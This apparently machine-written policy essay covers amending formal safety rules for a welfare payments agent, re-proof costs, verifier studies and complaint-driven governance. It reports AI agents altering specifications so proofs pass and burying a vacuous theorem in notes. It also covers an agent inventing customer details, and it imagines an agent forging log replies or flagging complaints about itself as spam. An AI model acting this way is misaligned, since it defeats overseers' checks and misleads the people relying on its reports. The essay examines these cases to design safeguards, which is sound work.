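The drafters' candidate amendment for the payments agent keeps the old notice rule and adds (notice, suspend, reply), which forbids a suspension after a notice until the claimant has replied. Before the amendment takes effect, engineers have to work out how much of the existing safety proof still applies, and someone has to check what no proof covers.

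### Which guarantees survive

Let $T_W$ be the set of traces the system can produce according to the world model $W$. The system satisfies a set of rules $N$ if none of those traces violates it:

$$T_W \cap \text{Viol}(N) = \varnothing.$$

Relaxing the rules shrinks $\text{Viol}(N)$. If it had no trace in common with $T_W$ before, it has none afterwards, so the old proof covers the relaxed rules too. Strengthening enlarges it, and the engineers then have to prove that the system produces none of the newly forbidden traces:

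$$T_W \cap \big(\text{Viol}(N') \setminus \text{Viol}(N)\big) = \varnothing.$$

If an amendment only adds a rule and the system stays the same, developers need to prove only that the system satisfies the new rule. They can reuse the old proof for the existing rules. Probabilistic guarantees work similarly. If the system violates the old rules with probability at most $\delta$ and the added rule with probability at most $\delta'$, it violates the amended set with probability at most $\delta + \delta'$.

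A change to the world model can do more damage to existing proofs, because it changes $T_W$ itself. Suppose a proof assumed that letters arrive within two days, and the postal service then cuts deliveries to one a week. The engineers would have to redo every proof that relied on the two-day assumption. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting this problem by having the world model list everything a person might do and making the verifier cover each possibility. A proof that allows for claimants who reply at any time or never would remain valid whatever the engineers later learned about when people answer letters.

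The payments agent doesn't satisfy the added rule yet, because its gate allows a suspension as soon as the log shows a notice. The engineers could leave that gate unchanged and add a second one after it to enforce the new rule. A suspension would have to pass both gates, so a bug in the second couldn't let through anything the first blocks, and the old proof would still hold.

By contrast, the company could delete the notice rule and its system would still be verified. If engineers later rebuilt the gate to stop giving notice, they would have to verify it again, but only against the weaker rules. Amendments that protect complainants therefore usually require new proof work, while amendments that loosen protection require none. A company that always chose the amendment that was easiest to verify would gradually weaken its specification without anyone deciding to do so.

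To prevent this, the ministry could require someone to judge each amendment on its merits before anyone estimates the cost of the proof, and require as much justification for relaxing the specification as for strengthening it. The estimates may be unreliable anyway. A developer on the mailing list for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, called predicting the cost of new proofs "a bit of a black art". In the same message, the developer said that people who request a new verified feature outside the team's plans need to bring enough funding, which welfare claimants can't do.

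### What re-proving costs

A kernel is the core program that controls everything else on a computer. In 2009, the seL4 team finished proving that its kernel does what its specification requires, and the proof took about 20 person-years. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) records how much work later changes took. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had AI agents write the proofs for xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines. The table compares what re-proving required in the two projects.

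| Kernel | Change | Cost of re-proving |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Small local optimisation that took about a day to write | 2–3 days for one person |
| seL4 | New system call that combines existing ones | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| seL4 | Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5–2 person-years |
| seL4 | Single-use reply permissions, under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| xv6 | Typical update to the source code (median of 25) | 35 minutes of agent time |
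| xv6 | Most expensive update, which also changed the specification | 12.2 hours of agent time |
| xv6 | Three changes to the hardware model | 0.8, 1.7 and 10.9 hours of agent time |

The seL4 figures show that a small change can take a lot of work to verify. The reply permissions took up little code, but they broke assumptions that much of the proof relied on. Drafters therefore can't assume that the amendment with the fewest edits will be the easiest to verify.

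The closest case to strengthening a rule is the seL4 team's proof that the kernel also keeps data confidential. The code hardly changed. The new proof took about 20 person-months, and the team spent almost as long making the old specification more precise and repairing the proofs that depended on it. So old proofs are reusable in principle, but engineers may have to rework them first.

AI has made this work much faster. The two kernels differ, as do the properties proved about them, but those differences are too small to explain the gap between a person-year and 12 hours. The xv6 project took 102 days from the first idea and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions. It also required rented computers and the time of two experts, who typed 6,058 prompts. An amendment would take longer than the 35-minute median, since most of those updates only moved code around in memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich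 found that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the process, and each attempt to strengthen them took about an hour.

Even so, a company can no longer convincingly argue that re-verifying something as small as the payments gate would cost too much. If revising the notice rule cost £100,000, as in the earlier example, most of the money would probably go on consultation and testing.

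### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading, but it is written in Lean, a language whose checker tests every step against basic logical axioms (Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains how). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct.

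Certifying the statement was a separate job. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that a program can run without solving the announced problem if somebody has weakened the statement. The verifiers could rule this out because Mathlib already contained a formal definition of the hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two comparison tools helped them confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

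A verifier can prove that the gate obeys the added rule, but there is no agreed definition of fair notice against which to check whether the rule is right. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, even though nobody has proved it, whereas claimants and ministries may never agree on what counts as a fair chance to respond.

AI-written proofs bring further risks. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent late in the xv6 project whether all the work was finished, it replied that the theorem about surviving crashes was still vacuous, because it assumed the computer started with a fresh disk after every crash. The agents' notes had mentioned this, but among so many irrelevant details that the researchers hadn't read them in full. Early on, agents had also changed specifications to make the proofs easier. The payments company should therefore keep the adopted rule in a file that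 the proof-writing agents can't edit, and check that the finished proof refers to that file.

People can do this kind of checking because they don't have to read the proof. One of the main xv6 theorems depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus an existing model of the processor, while the whole project has 1.6 million lines. Each notice rule fits on one line, though its terms also need definitions.

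The world model needs testing against reality as well. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on three reference implementations of the hardware, they found 35 differences from their model. For instance, their model had a disk carrying out requests in order, but the tests showed that a disk can reorder requests, so the researchers had to correct the model and update the proofs. The payments company could test its model by posting letters to volunteers and comparing the arrival dates with the log.

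### Five checks on the added rule

Before an amendment takes effect, the company should ask these questions in order:

1. Is the amended specification consistent? In every situation the system can reach, at least one option should break no rule.
2. Can the system still do its job?
3. Does the specification forbid the harm in every past upheld complaint that investigators traced to it? If $H$ is the set of those harmful traces, this means $H \subseteq \text{Viol}(N')$.
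4. Does it keep every earlier protection, so that $\text{Viol}(N') \supseteq \text{Viol}(N)$? If the drafters are relaxing a rule on purpose, it must at least respect the rights floor.
5. Whom does it newly burden?

The two notice rules can't contradict each other, because the agent can obey both by continuing to pay. But suppose the specification also requires the agent to suspend a payment within 60 days of a flag. If the claimant never replies, the agent must break either the deadline or the new rule on the sixtieth day. Software can find this conflict before any claimant is affected, but people have to decide which rule should take priority.

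Satisfying both notice rules doesn't show that the agent can still do its job, because a gate that refused every suspension would also satisfy them. The xv6 theorems similarly cover which outputs are allowed but don't guarantee that the kernel will produce any, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich also ran it to make sure that it did. The added rule allows the agent to suspend a payment once the claimant has replied, but the company should run the agent on past cases to see whether it does.

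Past complaints can serve as regression tests, which programmers rerun after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. The seL4 team reran its proofs in this way. The added rule correctly forbids the hospital patient's trace. But suppose another patient's daughter answered the letter to explain that her mother was in hospital, the log recorded a reply, and the agent stopped the payment. The added rule allows this trace, so the amendment fails the test.

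The drafters could fix this by recording "confirmed" and "disputed" as different events and letting only a confirmation end the prohibition. To keep using the old tests, they would have to relabel the replies in them, which they can do only if the company has kept the letters as well as the traces. They should also test the amendment on complaints that arrived while they were drafting it. At eleven complaints a quarter, six months of drafting would provide about 22 cases that had no influence on the wording.

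The amendment only adds a rule, so the earlier protections remain in place. Dividing replies into two kinds doesn't affect the old rule either, because that rule doesn't refer to either kind.

Analysts can find out whom the amendment burdens by searching the log for past suspensions that it would have blocked. Most of these would probably involve people who never reply. Suppose 300 such people a quarter each receive £400 a month that they are no longer entitled to, and a caseworker takes six months to reach each case. Each person would be overpaid by £2,400, and the total for each quarter's cases would be £720,000. If the ministry reclaimed the money at £40 a month from each person, repayment would take five years.

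The ministry could write off money paid during the wait, which would move the cost from claimants to taxpayers. It could also require caseworkers to reach these cases within two months, which would reduce the overpayment to £800 per case. The drafters might then let a caseworker's visit end the prohibition, as a reply does. But they would have to run the checks again, because if an attempted visit counted, the agent could stop the hospital patient's payment after a caseworker knocked at the patient's empty home. Only a visit in which the caseworker speaks to the claimant should count.

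### When the gate refuses

Blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't mean it will complete its task safely. Dantas and colleagues call the gap between the two the "verifier tax". Their main evidence is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions. The study tested two small open models in 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In some versions, the same model also acted as a verifier, which could reject an action and make the agent try again.

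At its best, the verifier caught nearly all forbidden actions, but the agents still rarely completed a task without breaking a rule. This low rate does not look like a large sacrifice for safety when compared with the results of agents that had no verifier. The table shows results for the version whose verifier knew the company's rules.

| Model and setting | All completed tasks: without verifier | All completed tasks: with verifier | Completed safely: without verifier | Completed safely: with verifier |
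|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The agents almost never completed tasks safely without the verifier, and adding it changed little. It clearly increased computation, since the agents with verifiers processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has replicated its figures. Today's best models are far more capable than these two and would probably recover from a refusal more often.

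More encouragingly, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple software checks before each action can help an agent complete more tasks by preventing database mistakes it can't undo later. The payments gate is this kind of check. Sah and colleagues' verifier was instead a language model judging text, and it was poor at detecting when an agent had made up a customer's details.

In one conversation without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent entered the name John Doe and the postcode 12345, and the system accepted them. If the payments agent could write to the log, it could get round the added rule in a similar way by recording a reply that never came. So only the systems that receive letters and calls should be able to record replies. Sah and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, which would reject any identifier that didn't come from an earlier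 database result.

The agent also needs something useful to do after a refusal. In nearly 85 per cent of the interventions Sah and colleagues studied, the agent failed to find a safe alternative. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that combines a gate with a checked plan and shows the agent which steps remain. For the payments agent, the next step could be to pass the case to a caseworker.

The company should test this by running the agent with both gates on a few hundred past cases, without affecting anyone's payments. It can then count how many cases end in a permitted suspension, how many go to a caseworker and how many get stuck. If many get stuck, the amendment shouldn't take effect yet, even if the proof is complete.

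## Deciding who may adopt an amendment

Suppose the payments agent's added rule passes every check. The engineers have proved that the gates enforce it, and it would have protected the hospital patient. Someone still has to decide whether that protection is worth overpaying several hundred claimants who never reply to letters, because that can't be settled by a proof or by any number of upheld complaints.

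An upheld complaint settles what happened to one person and what the company owes them. If it also changed the rule automatically, the first people to complain would in effect write the rule for everyone else. It therefore makes sense to decide separately whether to change the rule, but someone must be obliged to make that decision, unlike in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where no one was.

### Robodebt

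Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, which the Australian government piloted in 2015 and ended in June 2020. It spread the income that employers had reported to the tax office evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what people had declared. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second. Averaging gives A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights, so the student seems to have hidden income in the months without work. People had to explain such discrepancies. If they didn't reply, or the department found the explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed an overpayment and added a 10 per cent fee. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people.

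Many people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, summarises a Royal Commission's later findings. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. In March 2017, tribunal member and law professor Terry Carney held that averaging itself was unlawful. The department accepted that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling but kept using the method on everyone else.

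According to the Commission, this was possible partly because the first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions, so claimants couldn't cite earlier wins. If the department had appealed, the case would have moved to the second tier, which usually does publish. In May 2018 the department received internal advice not to appeal because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Commission also found that the department failed in its duty to tell the tribunal about earlier rulings. The department's secretary, who was legally required to take relevant rulings into account, never heard about them. The New Daily reported that the official in charge of internal reviews admitted to the Commission that she had not read a key 2017 ruling.

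The department's excuse was that tribunal members disagreed with each other. But according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Commission found that the 114 or so favourable decisions were made without considering the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful. Counting decisions on each side therefore made the question look more open than it was.

Better communication alone would probably not have been enough. In-house lawyers had warned in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Some officials knew about the problem, but nothing forced them to decide publicly how to respond.

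Australia has since changed the law. The Attorney-General's Department's *Overview Administrative Review Tribunal legislation* explains that a new tribunal replaced the old one on 14 October 2024. It must publish decisions that raise significant legal issues or have major implications for policy. Its President tells ministers about systemic issues, and ministers and agencies must tell a separate council what they did about them. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *News and updates* records the President's first notice of a systemic issue on 16 December 2024.

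Kyrou, who became that President, believes the new tribunal would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017. Kyrou acknowledges that an agency can still settle a case to avoid a ruling, but the President could alert ministers anyway. That seems an improvement, though ministers who wanted the savings might have reported that they intended to do nothing.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency document which groups a compliance process should exclude and, unless there is a technical obstacle, include the mechanism for excluding them in the technical specification. If the ministry in the payments example promised to spare hospital patients, the engineers' specification would have to include that promise.

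### Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike the Australian tribunal, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds, has a right to an answer when it recommends changing a rule. The Board decides appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and those decisions bind Meta. It can also recommend changes to the underlying policies. Meta doesn't have to adopt these changes, but according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*, it has committed to responding publicly within 60 days.

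The reported success rate depends on who counts and what they count. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the figures in the table, which are as of 18 August 2025, when the Board had made 317 recommendations.

| Status | Recommendations | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
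| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without publishing proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility assessment | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

The Board's headline figure is that 74 per cent of recommendations are implemented, in progress or work Meta says it already does, although the first four rows add up to about 77 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a newer, higher figure of 80 per cent of 326 recommendations, but this counts those the company had committed by the end of 2025 either to implement or to explore implementing. Full implementation has been proven for 19 per cent of recommendations.

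Each of these figures is defensible under its own definition. The Board deserves credit for publishing the categories, and Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains how the Board judges them independently of Meta. But a promise to look into something doesn't change a rule, and "work Meta already does" may mean the recommendation changed nothing. The percentages also give a clearer help page the same weight as a rewritten policy.

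Changes to the policies themselves seem to be the slowest. In an appendix covering the second half of 2025, Meta lists 43 policy recommendations, of which six were complete. Of the 46 on transparency and enforcement, 15 were complete. These counts cover only the recommendations Meta was still tracking, so they don't give a success rate for all five years.

The 60-day deadline is also weaker than it sounds, because Meta can meet it by answering that it is assessing feasibility. It gave that answer in June 2025 to a recommendation to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy on hateful conduct, and almost a year later it still listed the recommendation as in progress. In May 2026, by contrast, it answered a proposal for a separate policy on AI-generated content by saying it would take no further action. Critics can challenge a refusal like that more easily than an open-ended assessment.

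Meta can also change its policies without going through the Board. It revised its hateful conduct policy in January 2025, and the Board could only respond afterwards, as The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported that April. Among other things, the Board asked Meta to identify how the revision might harm LGBTQIA+ people. If a procedure governs only the changes that complainants request, the company can still undo those changes on its own.

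The Board has admitted to "frustrations", according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. In the same article, Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights argues that moderation on Meta's platforms has got worse since the Board began. A high implementation rate doesn't guarantee good results, though a decline wouldn't show that the Board failed, since moderation might have got even worse without it.

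### The Fair Food Program

The Fair Food Program, which began on Florida tomato farms, relies on legally binding agreements between the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farm workers' organisation, and large buyers such as McDonald's and Walmart. The buyers pay a small premium and agree not to buy from growers suspended for breaking the programme's code of conduct. A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, runs a 24-hour complaint line, investigates complaints and audits the farms. A grower who ignores its findings can lose major customers.

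The code has changed as problems became clear. In 2021 the programme made heat protections compulsory, including regular cool-down breaks during the hot months, partly because of workers' accounts of conditions in the fields. Representatives of both workers and growers take part in revising the rules. A complaint can therefore lead to a binding requirement for growers. There is no known count of how many clauses began as complaints, so the programme is stronger evidence that outsiders can enforce a code than that complaints reliably improve it.

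The payments company has one very large customer, the ministry, which could take the buyers' role by paying under the contract only if the company carries out adopted amendments. But Robodebt was a government's own scheme, so claimants also need some protection from the ministry.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic revise their documents

AI companies already publish and revise documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI released several dated versions of its Model Spec during 2025, with notes on the changes. That August it published a survey comparing the views of about 1,000 people with the document, and it changed some passages where the two differed. In October it extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. This followed months of public reports of such cases and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, so it is perhaps the nearest thing to an amendment prompted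 by complaints. Nothing obliged OpenAI to make the change or to reply to the people who had complained.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles for its Claude models with a much longer constitution that includes reasons for most of its instructions. Anthropic staff wrote it after seeking comments from outside experts and Claude models, and the company expects to keep revising it.

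In both cases the company decides whether to adopt an amendment. People can send feedback, but neither company is known to have a procedure that entitles anyone to a decision on the text after a complaint is upheld.

Dated versions, public comment and written reasons would work equally well for a formal specification, but adoption matters more there for two reasons. First, many complaints about an ordinary-language document need no change to the text, because a model can apply it sensibly to unforeseen cases. The payments gate can't use judgement, so any exception for hospital patients requires an amendment. Second, when OpenAI changes a sentence, it still has to train or instruct the model to follow it, with uncertain results, whereas once engineers install and verify an amended gate, the new rule binds the agent from the next suspension.

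### A procedure for the payments agent

The ministry could set up a panel of nine to adopt amendments: three from the ministry, three nominated by claimants' groups, and three independent members with experience of welfare law and software. The company would explain its system to the panel but have no vote. Investigators of individual complaints should not sit on the panel, since they would be judging their own diagnoses.

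The panel would have 60 days after receiving a checked draft to adopt it, reject it, or send it back once with a list of what to fix. Drafting needs a deadline too, or the company could keep a change under assessment for years. Six months after an investigator traces a harm to the specification, the panel should vote on the best draft available, even if claimants' groups had to commission it. If that draft hasn't passed the checks by then, the panel can adopt it only on condition that it later passes them.

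The panel would publish each decision with its reasons, any dissent and an estimate of whom the change would help and harm. It would also keep every version of the specification, with the dates it was in force, the complaints that led to each change and the matching proof. An investigator reviewing a two-year-old suspension could then find the rule that applied.

Different changes require different majorities. In the table, $N$ is the current specification, $N'$ the amended one, $F$ the rights floor, and $\text{Viol}$ the set of traces that break the rules, as before.

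| Change | Formal test | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | $\text{Viol}(N') \supset \text{Viol}(N)$ | Five of the nine members |
| Relaxation, or an alteration that allows anything previously forbidden | $\text{Viol}(N') \not\supseteq \text{Viol}(N)$, but $\text{Viol}(N') \supseteq \text{Viol}(F)$ | Seven of the nine, after a month of public comment on what the change would newly allow |
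| Weakening the rights floor | $\text{Viol}(N') \not\supseteq \text{Viol}(F)$ | Parliament only, after an independent human rights assessment |

An amendment that strengthens the specification needs five votes, so the claimants' three nominees must persuade at least two other members. An amendment that relaxes it needs seven votes, so at least one of those nominees must agree, since there are only six other members.

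Formal specifications make it easier to tell whether an amendment clarifies a protection or weakens it, which lawyers can dispute for weeks when a policy is written in ordinary language. With conditional norms, software can look for a trace that the old rules forbade and the new ones allow. If it finds one, the higher threshold applies. Both of the two-edit drafts for the hospital case would need seven votes, because they allow a suspension after a reply without any notice. The draft that keeps the old rule and adds another would need five.

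If five members can tighten a rule but loosening it takes seven, a rule made too strict is hard to correct. The panel could treat each tightening as a two-year trial, during which five votes would be enough to restore the previous version. After that, the higher threshold seems fair because people will have come to rely on the protection.

### Whether rules only tighten

Complaint by complaint, a specification could become so strict that the system is useless. Each amendment would help someone with a sympathetic story, and its costs would fall on people who aren't in the room. Suppose each one blocks 3 per cent of the justified suspensions the agent can still make. After 20 amendments, the agent can make

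$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

of them, so it has lost nearly half its usefulness without anyone voting for that.

The Oversight Board's record shows that complaints can also loosen rules. Meta had removed posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", for people it had designated as dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other. After Meta ended the blanket ban on the Board's recommendation, the Board measured a 19.5 per cent rise in the daily number of posts that used the word and had more than 50,000 views, though some of that rise may reflect the news during the period. The Board also obtained an exception for posts that raise awareness of sexual harassment, which covered more than 15,000 pieces of content in three months.

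The Board and the payments mechanism differ in who complains. Many people who appeal to the Board have had a post removed, so they suffer from rules that are too strict. The payments mechanism would hear mostly from people who lost a welfare payment because a rule was too loose. The panel should therefore seek out people harmed by a rule that is too strict, such as claimants with large debts because nobody stopped an overpayment, and caseworkers who can't clear their queues.

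The panel should also track the total effect of its amendments. It could agree in advance that the agent must remain able to make at least 80 per cent of justified suspensions. In the example above, the eighth amendment would push the agent below that limit. The panel would then have to relax another rule to offset the new protection, find a more precise rule, or openly lower the limit. Recording hospital admissions, for instance, might protect the same patients while blocking far fewer suspensions.

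It is sometimes right to tighten a specification even if the system becomes useless. If no rule lets the agent suspend payments without regularly cutting off people in hospital, the ministry should give the job back to caseworkers. The objection to tightening is convincing only when the lost suspensions did more good than harm.

### Complainants are not an electorate

People who complain differ from people who don't. A third of the cases users submitted to the Oversight Board in 2024 came from the United States and Canada, and 3 per cent came from sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly 15 per cent of the world's population. Some of that gap reflects where Meta's users live, but probably not all of it. The Board received 558,235 appeals that year and issued 65 decisions, so its choice of cases also matters a great deal.

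The best reply is that complainants provide evidence but don't vote on the amendment. A single trace like the hospital patient's can prove that a rule has a gap, even if the complainant is unusual.

This reply is incomplete, because choosing what the panel discusses is also a form of power. If blind claimants never complain, no draft about them will reach a vote. The panel should therefore be able to start a review itself, using the random phone surveys and log searches that analysts already need for finding patterns. Claimants' nominees on the panel help, but they too may know some groups better than others.

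### Frequent changes

A rule that changes every month is hard to follow or challenge. Advice centres would hand out outdated leaflets, and two neighbours with identical traces could get different results because their letters went out a week apart.

The panel could collect amendments and bring them into force twice a year. At eleven upheld complaints a quarter, the hospital patients' amendment might then wait while another 22 people complained, so this is only acceptable if caseworkers handle the risky suspensions in the meantime. (Emergency suspensions of the system itself can't wait for a vote at all.)

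It also helps to have different timing rules for amendments that strengthen protections and those that relax them. A new protection can apply immediately to cases already under way, since no claimant has planned around losing a payment. A relaxation should apply only to discrepancy flags raised after its start date, so that nobody loses a protection halfway through a case. Most claimants will never read the rule, but they need a notice to mean the same thing each time they get one.

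### Convenient changes only

A company that controls adoption can accept the changes that require little of it and study the others indefinitely. Meta's record is consistent with this, though some policy changes are slow because they are difficult.

Taking away the company's vote deals with only the most obvious part of the problem. The company still employs the engineers and can tell the panel that an inconvenient amendment is technically impossible or would take two years to prove. The independent members should be able to give the specification and the gate's code to outside engineers for a second opinion. This is much more practical now that AI agents can redo proofs for small systems in hours. If the outside engineers produce a working gate with a valid proof, they have shown that the amendment is possible.

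Funding is a harder problem. Meta pays for the Oversight Board, and Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) shows that the board's independence still depends on periodic commitments from the company it oversees. The ministry could instead fund the payments panel for a fixed term, but a ministry under pressure to cut spending also benefits when the agent suspends more payments. For that reason, ministry members hold only three of the nine seats, and the panel should publish its refusals in full, so that a court hearing the next claimant's appeal could read why the panel did not change the rule.

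## Why complaints come too late for irremediable harms

Even if everyone meets the deadlines, the payments panel may need six months to change a rule. The hospital patient can tolerate that delay, because the company pays the arrears in the first week and caseworkers handle the risky suspensions in the meantime. But suppose the patient had come home in January with no money for heating and died in a cold flat. The company could pay the arrears to the heirs and the panel could adopt a perfect notice rule, but neither would help the patient.

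### Severity in the Guiding Principles

According to the commentary to Principle 14 of the United Nations Guiding Principles, the severity of a harm depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, and scope is how many people it affects. The United Nations' official guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines a harm as irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the affected people to a situation at least equivalent to the one before it. Money therefore makes a harm remediable only as far as it can restore the person, so it can fully replace a missed welfare payment but not a lost leg.

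Under Principle 24, a company that can't address all its harms at once should start with the most severe ones and those that a delayed response would make irremediable. Many harms are remediable at first. If a company wrongly suspends someone's payments, it can completely undo the harm in the first week. Once the missed money has led to an eviction, the company can pay for a new flat, but perhaps not one near their doctor or their children's school. A company that handles complaints strictly in order of arrival therefore falls short of Principle 24. Its intake staff should ask every caller what will happen if the money doesn't come this week.

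Under the commentary to Principle 17, a company should prevent or mitigate harms that may happen and remedy those that already have. After a death, the company still owes the family the truth, an apology and compensation, but only prevention could have helped the person who died.

### Four kinds of irremediable harm

After a death or lasting injury, the person who knows most about what happened may be unable to complain. Relatives then have to complain instead, and they first have to discover that an AI system was involved. In the payments company's log, the claim of the patient who died in the cold flat would probably look like any other claim that ended with a death.

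Other victims can still complain, but money can't make up for what they lost. Children who were separated from their parents in the Dutch benefits affair can receive compensation, but they can't get back the years they spent apart. In such cases, the loss grows with every month the investigation takes.

Some harms have no identifiable complainant. Suppose news of wrongful suspensions frightens ill people out of applying for welfare. The ministry might notice that applications have fallen, but it couldn't tell who had needed the money and not applied, so it couldn't remedy the harm to any of them. The people harmed may not connect their situation with the payments agent either.

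Finally, a harm can disable the complaint process. An agent able to edit the log could erase the record of its own suspensions, and an AI system that sorts incoming complaints could mark complaints about itself as spam. The company might still be able to repay each person in principle, but it would no longer know whom to repay, and it would lose its means of finding any other harm.

### How many people are harmed before a fix

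A simple calculation shows what it costs to learn from complaints. Suppose harms occur at a rate of $h$ a week, and a share $q$ of them become upheld complaints. The company acts after $k$ upheld complaints, and the fix then takes $L$ weeks. On average, it takes $1/q$ harms to produce one upheld complaint and $k/q$ to produce $k$ of them. Another $hL$ people are harmed while the company works on the fix, so the expected total is

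$$\frac{k}{q} + hL.$$

With $q = 0.1$, $k = 5$, $h = 2$ and $L = 12$, this gives $50 + 24 = 74$ harms. By chance, the number could easily be 20 higher or lower. The table shows what happens when the company improves one or more parts of the process.

| Process | Harms before the company acts | Harms during the fix | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 24 | 74 |
| The fix takes one week | 50 | 2 | 52 |
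| Half of all harms become upheld complaints | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| One upheld complaint is enough | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Half become upheld complaints, and one is enough | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Every harm becomes an upheld complaint, one is enough, and the fix is immediate | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Even a grievance mechanism that works perfectly can prompt a revision to the safety specification only after at least one harm has occurred. This is acceptable when the harm is a late payment that the company can make up within days, but not when it is a death.

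The first term, $k/q$, doesn't depend on how often the harm occurs. If it happened twice a decade instead of twice a week, the company would still need 50 harms on average to get five upheld complaints, but 50 harms would take 250 years. A company is therefore least likely to discover rare harms through complaints within a system's lifetime. The second term grows with use. If the ministry gave the agent ten times as many cases, the agent would harm about 240 people during the 12 weeks the fix takes.

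The calculation optimistically assumes that people complain immediately and that investigators uphold valid complaints the same day. If complaining and investigating took 20 weeks in total, another 40 people would be harmed, bringing the expected total to 114. The calculation also assumes that harms occur one at a time. If a faulty update suspended 40,000 payments overnight, the first complaint would arrive after all 40,000 people had lost their money.

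### What the absence of complaints proves

A company may argue that its system has handled a million cases without a complaint of serious harm. This record is reassuring only to the extent that people would have reported such harm.

Let $p$ be the chance of harm in each use, $N$ the number of uses and $q$ the share of harms that lead to a complaint. If the uses are independent, the chance of receiving no complaints is

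$$(1-pq)^N \approx e^{-Npq}.$$

The probability of receiving no complaints falls to 5 per cent when $Npq$ is about 3. A company with no complaints can therefore rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only an expected number of harms, $Np$, above about $3/q$. A million uses without a complaint are compatible with about 30 harms if people report one harm in ten, and about 300 if they report one in a hundred.

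Calculating the chance directly gives nearly the same answer. If 30 people were harmed and each had a one-in-ten chance of complaining, the chance that none complained would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 per cent.

A longer period without complaints does lower the *rate* of harm that remains plausible. To show with the same confidence that harm occurs less than once per million uses on average, the company would need 30 million uses without a complaint, which would take 150 years if the payments agent reviewed 200,000 cases a year. The system would also have to stay the same throughout, since a new version of the agent or a new group of claimants might carry a different risk.

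All of this requires a value for $q$. The phone survey of claimants could supply one for late payments. For deaths that nobody has connected with the system, and for harms that disable the complaint process, $q$ may be close to zero, in which case a lack of complaints is little evidence that no harm occurred.

### The first ChatGPT self-harm lawsuit against OpenAI

A series of lawsuits over ChatGPT and self-harm shows how such delays occur in practice. Lawsuits are slower and more adversarial than a grievance mechanism, and most of the claims in these lawsuits are still allegations, but their dates are public.

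Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to *News Alert* (2025), a summary by his parents' lawyers. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son from people close to him and encouraged him to take his own life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company.

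OpenAI admitted the same day, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones. ChatGPT might refer someone to a crisis line at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI said it had "learned over time" about this problem, so it must have had some evidence of it before the suit.

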